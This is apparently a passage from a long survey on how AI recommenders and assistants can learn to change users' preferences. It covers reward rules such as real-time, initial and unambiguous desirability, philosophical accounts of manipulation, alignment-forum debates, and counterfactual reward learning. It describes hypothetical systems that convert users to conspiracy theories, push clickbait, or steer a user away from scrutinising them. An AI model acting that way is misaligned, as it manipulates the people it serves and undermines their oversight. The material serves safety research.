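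A defender of real-time reward can say that, if these numbers are right, the system has done Bob a favour, because his later enjoyment is real and outweighs his earlier distaste. But this assumes that 100 points from converted Bob are worth as much as 100 points from ordinary Bob, and economists and philosophers have long disputed such comparisons. Weighting the scores differently may not help much. If we halve all of converted Bob's scores, conversion still comes out ahead, but from the fourth step instead of the third.

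The defender might also say that if ordinary Bob really objected, he would have given conversion a score low enough to outweigh everything that came later. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets him vote strategically. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two would outbid each other indefinitely.

Another of their examples is a stronger objection to real-time reward, because the person prefers inaction in both states of mind. In the first state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence brings about the second state, in which the person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The preference for inaction is 5 points in both. But over three steps, inaction earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore chooses influence, against the person's preference in both states,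 because the person scores everything higher in the second. Riggable learners have much the same fault when they accept a sure loss.

Most people will side with ordinary Bob, but their reason isn't in the scores. Carroll and colleagues show this with a different story that has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. A nudge energises her, and without one she ends up tired. Many people would side with energised Diana, the person the system brings about, although some would call the nudges paternalistic. A rule based only on the scores and the probabilities has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't be right about both if one of them should be influenced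 and the other shouldn't.

### The reluctant poet

Bob's case seems to favour using the preferences a person had at the start as a fixed standard for judging everything. Carroll and colleagues call this *initial reward*. A case they adapt from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* shows how this can go wrong.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Under his initial preferences, the assistant does best by making him a poet and encouraging him for as long as it can. But every further step scores −10 under the preferences he has once he is writing.

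With initial reward, no change in Derek's preferences can raise the score, so the assistant has no control incentive over them. But his preferences still change as a side effect of giving him what he asked for. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader idea of influence. They compare how a person's reward function develops with how it would have developed had the system done nothing. Under their definition, a scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the two differ. This includes accidental influence, so a system rewarded only for acting at random would have such an incentive if random actions happened to change people's preferences.

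Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. People knowingly give up happiness for an achievement, and Derek's ambition allowed for some unhappiness, so his assistant could reasonably help him start. Its behavior becomes hard to defend later, when it keeps urging on Derek a life he no longer wants and gives his objections no weight.

Initial reward can also cause lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his ordinary state of mind. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept Bob in his beliefs, he will say he is happy with them.

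Carroll and colleagues imagine a milder case in a cooperative cooking game. The human player likes delivering finished soups and doesn't care about putting onions in pots, but enjoys each task more the more they do it. A robot partner that goes by the player's initial tastes has a reason to stop the player from using even one onion, since that might start a liking for the task. It would do this even when using the onion would raise the team's score. A robot that goes by real-time reward has a reason to encourage the liking. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes adding onions has more to enjoy, and the robot might block the plates until the player gives up and learns to like adding onions.

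### Eight answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring a system's behaviour. The recommender simulations had already used three of these rules (real-time, initial and natural shifts) to value items.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Appeal | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It converts Bob if it counts three steps or more |
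| Final | The person's at the end, for every step | People often judge best in hindsight | It converts Bob even if it counts only one step |
| Initial | The person's at the start, for every step | The system seems to gain nothing by changing anyone | It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have been at each step had the system done nothing | People can still change by themselves | It treats Derek in the same way |
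| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter the course of their preferences | It forbids influence outright | It often permits nothing except inaction, and it rules out a good teacher |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | The system can't trade the present for a more pliable future | It chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | It works if the designer is right | Somebody has to choose, and choosing Derek's ambition makes him a poet |
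| Unambiguously desirable | Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Nobody the person might become can call the system worse than nothing | It leaves Diana on the couch |

Under the final rule, the assistant converts Bob in a single step because converted Bob then gives the conversion a score of 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The rule produces an odder plan for Derek, in which the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, apparently so that he is ambitious again when he gives his verdict and approves of all the poetry.

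Natural shifts would leave an ordinary Bob alone. It also lets preferences develop, so it causes less lock-in than initial reward. It fails with Derek because he would have stayed ambitious if left to himself, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. Path-specific objectives, a family of designs that leave certain routes of influence out of the score, use a similar baseline. For a deployed system, the baseline is a matter of choice. Researchers who study social media have compared recommendation algorithms with chronological feeds, other algorithms, random posts and no platform at all, and each comparison gives a different account of what the algorithm changed.

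The clickbait case shows another weakness of the initial reward and natural shifts rules. A recommender can offer a user solid news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the service. Under either rule, the recommender keeps choosing clickbait, because it is judged by the preferences of a user who never becomes disillusioned. Ignoring changes of mind protects people from a manipulator, but here it also means ignoring something true that the user has learned about the service.

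One ambitious version of the privileged rule is *coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. An AI following it would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can enter that state of mind and report what they want, so the designer would have to guess.

Existing training methods fit these rules only roughly. Recommenders that learn by reinforcement from users' clicks come close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the myopic rule if each whole answer counts as a step, but if each fragment of an answer counts as a step, it resembles the final rule, because the evaluator judges the answer after reading all of it. A chatbot that learned a user's preferences once, then trained on long simulated conversations to satisfy them, would follow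 the initial rule. A therapy chatbot trained this way would encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the user endorsed at the start, even if he was bound to question them later.

These comparisons rest on strong assumptions, including that the system can identify the state of mind of the person giving feedback. Without these assumptions, the learned reward blends feedback from many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues regard this blend as a privileged reward function that nobody deliberately chose, and see little reason to expect it to strike the right balance.

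### A rule that every self can accept

Carroll and colleagues devised the last rule, unambiguous desirability, to allow good influence without first having to say which influence is good. A policy π passes if, for every reachable state of mind θ,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

where EU_θ is the expected total as judged in that state of mind and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy is better by one state of mind and at least as good by all the rest.

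The rule sometimes permits action. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but the future cook, the future teacher and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. An assistant may therefore encourage Taylor in either direction. It may not convert Bob or nudge Diana, because one of each person's two selves objects. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings the rule permits only inaction, and suggest that a system's designers should then ask whether to build it at all.

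The rule may also be less protective than it appears. In another of their examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. He now drinks the amount he originally wanted, so his score by his initial preferences rises from −1 to 0. But he is also worried and still short of his new target, so by his new preferences the same two units score −5.

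Unambiguous desirability permits this because the man thinks two units of water are better than one whatever his state of mind, so every self approves. Under the rule, each self compares amounts of water but doesn't judge whether getting more was worth becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues say that the policies the rule selects harm no self, which is true if each self's standard is held fixed. But the man could still be worse off for having moved from one self to another. They acknowledge the underlying limitation, that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one reward function to another, and suggest allowing this in future work.

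### Looking further ahead, or less far

A designer could change the optimisation horizon instead of changing whose judgement counts. Some researchers recommend short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others have found cases in which a longer horizon removes it. Carroll and colleagues explain this disagreement by separating three effects.

A longer horizon lets the system learn more kinds of influence. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's politics, a system trained on single conversations can't learn to do it by planning across them. A longer horizon also gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh its initial downsides, as in Bob's case, where conversion isn't worthwhile until the third step. But it also lets the system account for delayed harm. Clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust afterwards, so a recommender that considers only one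 step chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead usually chooses the news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

One constructed example shows all three effects. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Steps counted | Inaction | Influence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not yet possible | Inaction |
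| 5 | 5 | 4 | Inaction |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Inaction |

A designer who tested this system with a horizon of 5 or 16 steps would find it safe, but it would be unsafe at any horizon in between. In real systems, each kind of influence has its own thresholds, so lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted.

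Longer horizons can't be relied on to reveal the harm of changing a person's preferences, because the score may not register any. Carroll and colleagues prove this for real-time reward in a simplified class of cases, where a person can move from one reward function to a second but not back. If a system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than the best it can earn by leaving her alone, then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough, because the later gains outweigh any fixed initial loss of reward.

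It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks only the next video but uses a prediction of how long the user will stay in the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Suppose also that its developers repeatedly retrain the prediction on what happened under the latest version. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy a long-horizon learner would have found. Real services change too much, and their predictions are too imperfect, for the proof to apply exactly. But the result, like the hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues found, means that designers can't conclude that a system effectively optimises for only one step just because its training objective includes only one.

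### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers faced this problem before AI assistants existed, because people make choices that change what they care about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes taking a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured remaining child-free, while his values as a parent might have favoured adopting. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may be in the same position.

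In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes two theories of what it is rational to do. A person should act on the aims she has now according to the present-aim theory, and do what will be best for her life as a whole according to the self-interest theory. Carroll and colleagues think their initial rule is broadly equivalent to the present-aim theory. They find the self-interest theory harder to translate, because "best as a whole" doesn't specify who is judging. Parfit held that nobody can judge this from outside time, since every evaluation comes from someone at a particular moment. Adding up all the satisfied desires is also inadequate, as his example of the addictive drug showed.

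The philosopher L. A. Paul drew a more drastic conclusion in 2014. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her argument, there is no rational basis for a decision that changes the self, because it changes the values one would use to make it.

Pettigrew disagrees, and proposes that a person in this position should think of herself as a group made up of her different selves and choose on the group's behalf. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, she gives each past, present and future self a weight and takes the weighted average of their values. This makes the decision rational in a familiar way, but the result depends almost entirely on the weights. If ordinary Bob and converted Bob count equally, showing conspiracy theories averages 0 per step and doing nothing averages −45, so the group chooses to convert him. Ordinary Bob needs about 65 per cent of the weight to prevent it.

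Paul reviewed the book in 2022 and wasn't convinced. Carroll and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they raise two objections. A person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make a plan and then abandon it, even if the weights are reasonable each time. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values they are supposed to weigh. Ordinary Bob gives −100 to being shown conspiracy theories even if he has become a believer, and that score seems already to reflect his low opinion of the happy believer he might become.

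Weights are even harder to justify for an assistant than for a person choosing for herself. When Pettigrew decided about adoption, the future father whose values he considered would have existed because of his own choice, whereas converted Bob exists because of a system that scores higher the more his opinion counts. The philosopher Krister Bykvist has argued that we should consider how each person we might become would evaluate the life they would be living. Carroll and colleagues object that undue influence may have shaped those future selves. The same problem affects Parfit's advice about the party and *King Lear*.

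Pettigrew also proposed a test for *nudges*, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. The test requires the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it happens. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to systems that act repeatedly. Neither includes an account of what makes a change of values legitimate.

### Helping without a complete theory

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can build systems that act only when every version of the person would approve, but such systems will often do nothing. Or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Each of the eight rules they compare either can lead to influence a person would have reason to resent or is too cautious to be much use.

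The examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would in practice. The model also supplies every reward function a person could come to have and the probability of each change, all of which a real system would have to learn. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even when the designer has this information. Better measurement therefore wouldn't solve the problem by itself, but it could help a designer determine whether she is dealing with a Bob or a Diana, which she can't do from the scores alone.

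They remain cautiously optimistic because people already help one another without having solved the problem. A friend can usually help someone through a change of career in a way that both find acceptable, though neither has a theory of whose preferences should count. Societies also hold elections despite proofs that no voting system can meet every reasonable requirement. An assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs that aren't provably optimal. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a friend doesn't choose her words by searching for whatever will most raise a score, and she rarely advises millions of other people at once.

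Later work mostly accepts the diagnosis but disagrees about what to do next. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the DR-MDP model and treats alignment as guiding how preferences develop. It argues that requiring only robustness makes alignment trivial unless we add an account of which changes are good, and it uses unambiguous desirability as an example. This is slightly too strong as a general claim, since the unambiguous desirability rule does help Taylor, but it is right about Bob and Diana. Guiding preferences makes the missing account more urgent, because somebody has to decide where to guide them.

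The forum post *Static vs Dynamic Alignment* favors a system that follows what a person wants now over one that follows what she wanted when the system was trained, though it expects training to produce the second kind. Following present wants would get Alice her fast food and avoid lock-in. But if the system also plans ahead to satisfy the wants she will have later, it has the same incentive as the system that converted Bob.

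Another response is to question whether preferences adequately represent human values and whether AI systems should be aligned with them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes both assumptions. AI systems could be aligned with norms instead, but norms also change. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds that researchers working on adaptive systems largely agree that alignment should respond to gradual changes in norms and social expectations instead of being tied to preferences at one point in time.

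A system that serves a whole society may also be able to influence how people's preferences change. In 2013, David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia proposed a method of collective decision-making that chooses policies for a population whose preferences change over time. On Carroll and colleagues' reading, the best policy under this method could begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions would lead people to agree later.

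## Telling manipulation from honest influence

Bob and Diana have identical scores, yet many people would treat them differently. An obvious way to distinguish them is to forbid manipulation and allow other influence. To make a machine follow that rule, a designer has to define manipulation. Philosophers paid little attention to everyday manipulation until recently, and they disagree about how to define it.

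### Five cases

Any proposed definition should give sensible answers in cases like these:

- A man wants his friend to skip a flight and come to his party. He tells her about several recent plane crashes, all real, and mentions neither the party nor the flights that landed safely.
- A campaigner asks an audience for money for a hospital burns unit. She describes one child's injuries accurately, and people cry and give.
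- A man asks a therapist to rid him of his fear of dogs. She does it with weeks of exercises that he only roughly understands.
- A law student takes a geology class, loves it and gives up law.
- A dealer offers a man free heroin and truthfully warns him that he will soon want more. He takes it, and he does.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the example of the plane crashes in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* to show that people can manipulate one another by telling the truth. Most people would object to what the friend and the dealer do, and accept the other three. A definition of manipulation suitable for an AI system should match these judgments unless there is a good reason for it to differ.

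### Four accounts and their counterexamples

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main accounts of manipulation. One account, which defines it as influence that bypasses reason, is too narrow. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as people imagine, but it leaves out guilt trips and the plane crashes. The woman thinks carefully about what her friend tells her, and the trouble is what he chose to tell her. If we broaden the definition to any non-rational influence, graphic warnings about texting while driving would also count as manipulation, and so would dressing up for a job interview.

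Another idea is that manipulation is trickery. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. Iago does this to Othello, and the friend does it by drawing too much attention to a rare danger. *Interpersonal Manipulation* ultimately rejects the trickery account but grants that it avoids counterexamples that seriously weakened rival accounts. The trickery account has trouble with a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent who gives in may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate.

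Nagging fits a pressure account, on which the manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person without going as far as coercion. For example, a doctor might let a patient see that he will be upset if she turns down a drug, and she takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account doesn't cover Iago or the plane crashes, but most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

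Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that influence is manipulative when it is hidden. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, her friends put the finest martinis in front of her. In the other, they know she worries about her weight, so they post true articles about alcohol and calories where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. Although she makes the better decision in the second version, Susser and colleagues hold that only the friends who post the articles manipulate her, because she doesn't know that anyone is trying to influence her.

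Influence can be open even if the people it affects don't fully understand how it works. Susser and colleagues discuss the graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Few smokers could explain how the pictures affect them psychologically, but smokers know roughly why the pictures are there. The influence would have been hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoking. By the same reasoning, the therapist isn't manipulating her patient, because he knows what she is trying to do even if he couldn't say how it works.

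Nagging and guilt trips are also a problem for this account, because they are easy to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that if the person can't resist, the influence is coercion, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has merely acted on bad reasons. This reply keeps the definition consistent but is little help to a designer. On this view, an assistant that openly nagged the woman until she stopped complaining about the hum would not be manipulating her, yet she could still rightly object.

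The table applies each account to the five cases, with the bypassing account in both its strict and its loose form.

| Is it manipulation? | Bypasses reason (strict) | Any non-rational influence | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crashes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speech | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Therapy | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Geology class | No | No | No | No | No |
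| Heroin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later, through withdrawal | No |

Defining manipulation as trickery gives the expected answer in every case, but only because we already know that the fear of flying is excessive and that nobody has good reason to want a heroin habit. The student's parents might also say that there is no good reason to want to study geology. A designer who could reliably tell which desires are faulty would have little need to ask people what they want.

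Philosophers also disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standard, so an assistant that sincerely believes the hum is harmless can't manipulate the woman by talking her into the same view. Using an objective standard instead would require someone to write it down.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle's more recent answer is that both work by causing a mistake. A tricked person has a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and a pressured person acts against her own better judgement. Others think there is no definition to find. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that there is no clear boundary between cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation,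 thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

He may well be right about law, where courts can deal with hard cases as they arise. Gaps in the definition matter more in training, because the model tends to learn whatever manipulation the definition leaves out, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking chatbot's lies.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

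Accounts of manipulation by people rely heavily on the manipulator's motives, and it isn't obvious what motive a recommender system has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one way around this from Michael Klenk, who thinks manipulators are negligent because they choose their methods without regard to whether those methods show the other person any reasons. A system that uses whatever method raises its ratings fits that description even if it isn't scheming.

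Carroll and colleagues take manipulation by AI systems apart into four elements and find difficulties with each.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the system's reward in training. Incentives probably explain much of the manipulation that systems learn, but they don't define it, because a language model can pick up manipulative talk from novels without being rewarded for it.

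Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They want to separate a system that finds a trick by chance from one that uses it consistently. They don't mean that the system has a mind, and they don't excuse its designers. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to maintain its influence on the person. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, partly because a trained system's internal model of the world is usually hard to interpret.

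*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. Covertness is hard to measure because people may misunderstand how the system works, and asking them whether the system changed them encourages them to say yes.

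*Harm* means that the person would have been better off, on balance, without the action. Some influence that works through people's inertia seems to do good. For example, many more people register as organ donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in, though this arguably overrides their deliberation.

If AI systems played the leading roles in the five cases, incentive and intent wouldn't separate the good ones from the bad. A fundraising system, a therapy system and a system that tells people about plane crashes could all have both. So could the geology tutor. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn has, by design, an incentive to change their beliefs. They mention a stricter proposal that would count all intentional influence as manipulation. It would make the tutor useless, and it doesn't allow for the student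 who asks a system to get him interested in maths.

The remaining criteria are covertness and harm. Judged by covertness, the friend's use of plane crashes is manipulation, but the dealer's influence is not, because he hides nothing. Judged by harm, the dealer's influence is manipulation, but the friend's trick would still be dishonest even if the woman's trip would have been miserable. Whether geology harmed the law student depends on whether we ask the lawyer he would have been or the geologist he became, a problem the DR-MDP model doesn't solve.

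Researchers still use covertness a good deal to identify manipulation, often sensibly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The definition suits the paper's project, an interface that discloses such tactics. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to identify the purposefully manipulative techniques that the European Union's AI law prohibits. It calls covertness a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

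### Byrnes's argument that the concept dissolves

Most of this work assumes that there is a real distinction to find, even if its edges are blurred. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, doubts that any version of it will be useful for that purpose. He presents his case in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). In outline, it runs:

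1. People can't predict one another's behaviour in detail, but they can often predict where it is heading. Someone watching a friend reach for his coffee doesn't foresee every movement of his arm, but knows that he will end up drinking.
2. They explain this by picturing a self inside the friend that wants the coffee, and they feel that this wanting has no cause behind it. This is the intuition of free will.
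3. They judge manipulation by tracing an action back to such a self. If a man lies about what a button does and a woman presses it, they trace the press to his will and not to hers.
4. No such uncaused wanting exists. Even a person's deepest desires come from biology, circumstances and other people.
5. The better an observer can predict someone, the less sense it makes for that observer to think in terms of an uncaused self.
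6. A very capable machine will predict people well, and its concepts will come to match the world as it is.

Byrnes concludes that a wish not to manipulate people might not restrain such a machine. If it also wanted something else, it could gradually shift people's norms in that direction while regarding everything it did as helpful advice. He notes that people who are good at influencing others already do this, and that they buy books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than *How to Manipulate People*.

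He considers the reply that people know their desires have causes and manage to be helpful anyway. An AI early in its development might share the human intuition and accomplish a good deal with it. But he compares the intuition to the impression that the moon follows you at night. A NASA engineer can have that impression and still plot a course to the moon, because she uses physics to do it. Likewise, an AI that planned with an accurate model of people would have little need for the intuitive model, and the concept of manipulation is part of that intuitive model.

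The fourth premise is hard to deny, but the third is much easier to question, because people can describe manipulation without assuming that anyone's will is uncaused. For example, one commenter on Byrnes's post described deception as using falsehoods or partial truths to give someone predictably wrong beliefs, after which the victim acts in a way that serves the deceiver. That description covers the button and the plane crashes, but not the heroin. Susser and colleagues go further and call the perfectly uninfluenced decision-maker a fiction. They hold that a person governs herself when she treats her own reasons as authoritative, whatever shaped them.

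Byrnes replied to the commenter that the free-will picture affects how people think even when they don't mention it, and that he had separately considered definitions that don't rely on it. This is fair, but it means the free-will argument gives a good reason not to rely on the everyday intuition without showing that no better definition exists. To show that, Byrnes has to reject the candidates one at a time, and he presents his conclusion as a current guess.

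### Repairing the ordinary concepts

Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, thinks Byrnes rejects too much. In a comment on the post, he points out that control theory already has an unmysterious version of wanting: a system controls for a quantity if it keeps pushing that quantity towards an intended value. This description remains true even if one asks what caused the system to do so. Harms claims that much of our ordinary talk about people's goals, including corrigibility, can be repaired in this way.

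Byrnes agreed that well-defined notions of optimisation overlap with the ordinary idea of wanting, but he thought it pointless to argue whether they are "really" the same concept.

The repair helps explain what it means to have a goal, but manipulation is about how a person comes to have one. A thermostat still controls for temperature just as well after a burglar changes its setting. Byrnes makes a similar point about another definition of agency. If an AI brainwashed him into wanting to maximise paperclips, he would pursue them cleverly and still count as an agent. Harms, whose formal measure penalises good counsel along with manipulation, has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to define the difference.

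### Parts that must not manipulate one another

John Wentworth argues indirectly that a usable concept of manipulation exists. He suggests that general intelligence may work by splitting problems into subproblems and handing each to a copy of the same problem-solver. A copy could often make more progress on its subgoal by overwriting another copy's subgoal, so that both worked on the same one. A mind whose parts did this would never finish anything complicated. So any general intelligence built this way must have some arrangement that stops its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural one, which people may already use without being able to describe it. He calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't reveal what the arrangement is.

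Byrnes replied with the example of a wet sweater. Suppose he wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry it, but the only way is a very hot dryer, which would shrink it. The part of his mind that is working on the sweater doesn't solve this by deleting his wish to look nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind has no such separate parts and works more like someone who looks closely at one corner of a large painting while remembering the rest.

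Wentworth answered that the sweater-drying part would do better by taking attention meant for the other goal, and that this happens in practice. People get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice that they missed their real goal and learn from it.

Another participant thought that Wentworth's point holds even for a mind that does one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string round her finger as a reminder, but she doesn't consider making herself vomit so that she will be hungrier and buy more. Even when she plans how to manage her own future behaviour, she leaves some methods out, and this needs explaining.

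If minds work roughly as Wentworth supposes, his argument makes it less likely that non-manipulation is an illusion peculiar to people. It is less clear that the same arrangement would work between a machine and its overseer. The parts of one mind share a goal, which determines what interference is harmful. The woman and her assistant share a goal only if the designer has already made the assistant want what she wants, and what she wants may change as they talk.

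### Changes a person would stand behind

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggests asking which changes of mind a person regards as *legitimate*. He starts from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, called Reflection. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, explains it as the idea that people should treat their future selves as experts. In symbols, for any claim A and any level of confidence x,

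P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = x) = x

Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the sleeper train will be too noisy for her. She learns that by this evening, after reading a survey of passengers, she will put the chance at 80 per cent. She should move to 80 per cent now, because her later self will know more than she does.

The principle has many apparent exceptions. People shouldn't defer to the opinions they will hold after they forget what they had for lunch, get drunk, or have someone deliberately make them doubt their own memory. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, handles forgetting by having people defer to what their future self would believe if she also had the evidence they have now. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's principle as being about learning, or favourable changes in general.

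Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it respects Reflection and illegitimate if it doesn't. If the traveller learned that an hour with an airline's salesman would raise her estimate to 80 per cent, she might well stay near 30, in which case the change would be illegitimate by her own standards. *Legitimate Deliberation* gives a more general definition of endorsement, in which Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects that she would adopt them on learning what they are. The definition also covers changes in preferences, because it extends to judgements of how good an outcome is. Many people don't want to try heroin although they know that they would enjoy it and want more, and Demski's explanation is that they don't regard this change in their preferences as legitimate.

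This test can separate Bob from Diana, which the scores could not. Ordinary Bob wouldn't defer to the opinions he would hold after a week of conspiracy theories. Tired Diana may well think that her energised self would be a better judge of whether to exercise. The test also holds up well against Byrnes's argument, because whether Diana would defer is a fact about her, however accurately a machine can predict her.

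The test doesn't always give good answers, though. Converted Bob would probably reject any opinions he would form by reading an article that debunks his theories, so a system that respected his view would leave him as he is. The answer also depends on what a person knows about the change. The woman with the flight trusts her friend, so she would defer to the opinion she will have after talking to him unless she knew how he had picked his stories. An AI system could also change her sense of what is legitimate before changing anything else.

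Demski doesn't claim to have solved the problem. He describes legitimacy as convenient terminology and expects a full account of it to be about as complicated as human values. He has also been thinking about training a fast, capable system to predict where a slow but trustworthy process of reflection would end up. Such a system would have a reason to let people correct it as long as it expected their feedback to be legitimate, because cutting them off would deprive it of information.

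### Leaving it to judgement

Some people who replied to Byrnes think no definition is needed. One accepts that people's long-term wants are too unsettled to draw a sharp line between manipulation and help, but says people can judge for themselves. The user tells the system not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to ask her about borderline cases. She may not get the future she would most want by some ideal standard, but she gets one she likes a great deal, both beforehand and afterwards. Designs that rely on a person's approval build on the same idea.

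Another participant points to therapy and coaching as clear cases of honest influence, because people agree in advance to be changed. A sceptic replies that a fair number of these people later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. People who agree to be changed are predicting how they will see the change afterwards, and they can be wrong. Byrnes observes that a brainwashed person is happy to have been brainwashed, so asking people only afterwards doesn't work either.

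A longer exchange concerned a machine that wants as many pink ponies as possible but may not do anything its user would call manipulation. One participant predicted that it would persuade the user in ways she wouldn't object to at the time, but which any outside observer would call severe manipulation. Another, defending human judgement, replied that if an honest system tells her it is presenting ponies in a flattering light and she lets it continue, she must be fine with ponies. The first participant thought the machine would first steer her away from asking how it was presenting them, or arrange for someone less suspicious to ask.

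The defender answered that a machine that really wanted to follow her instruction would use all its abilities to notice when it was breaking the instruction, instead of looking for a way around it. That fairly describes what a designer should want. For today's systems, human judgement of cases is probably the best test available, and it would settle all five cases above fairly easily. It becomes less reliable the more a system stands to gain from what the person decides, because the system then has more reason to look for gaps in the person's judgement.

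## Designs that remove the incentive to change preferences

A system that gains nothing when a person changes her mind has no incentive to look for weaknesses in her judgement. Some researchers therefore try to remove the gain, without defining manipulation. Their designs make the system judge a plan by preferences that the plan can't affect, such as those the person has now or those she would have had if the system had behaved differently.

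### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues explain one such design with an envelope. If designers tell a new system to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the system can find out what the envelope contains but can't change it. If they tell it to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour's time, it will write one itself that is easy to maximise. But they could also tell it to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour's time if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own note, but it can't learn from that note what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

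This is *counterfactual reward learning*, and it can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a fixed default policy, π₀. For each environment μ that the system might be in, the probability of a reward function R is then

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

where the sum runs over the complete histories h. The learning rule, P(R | h), is the same as before, but the system applies it to the histories that the default policy would have produced, not to the one its own actions produce. Its actions can still help it work out which environment it is in.

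For the woman with the hum, the default might be to ask her once, in neutral words, what she would like done. The assistant's goal is then whatever she would have answered to that question. Spending an hour telling her how soothing hums are might change her mind, but it would not raise the assistant's score.

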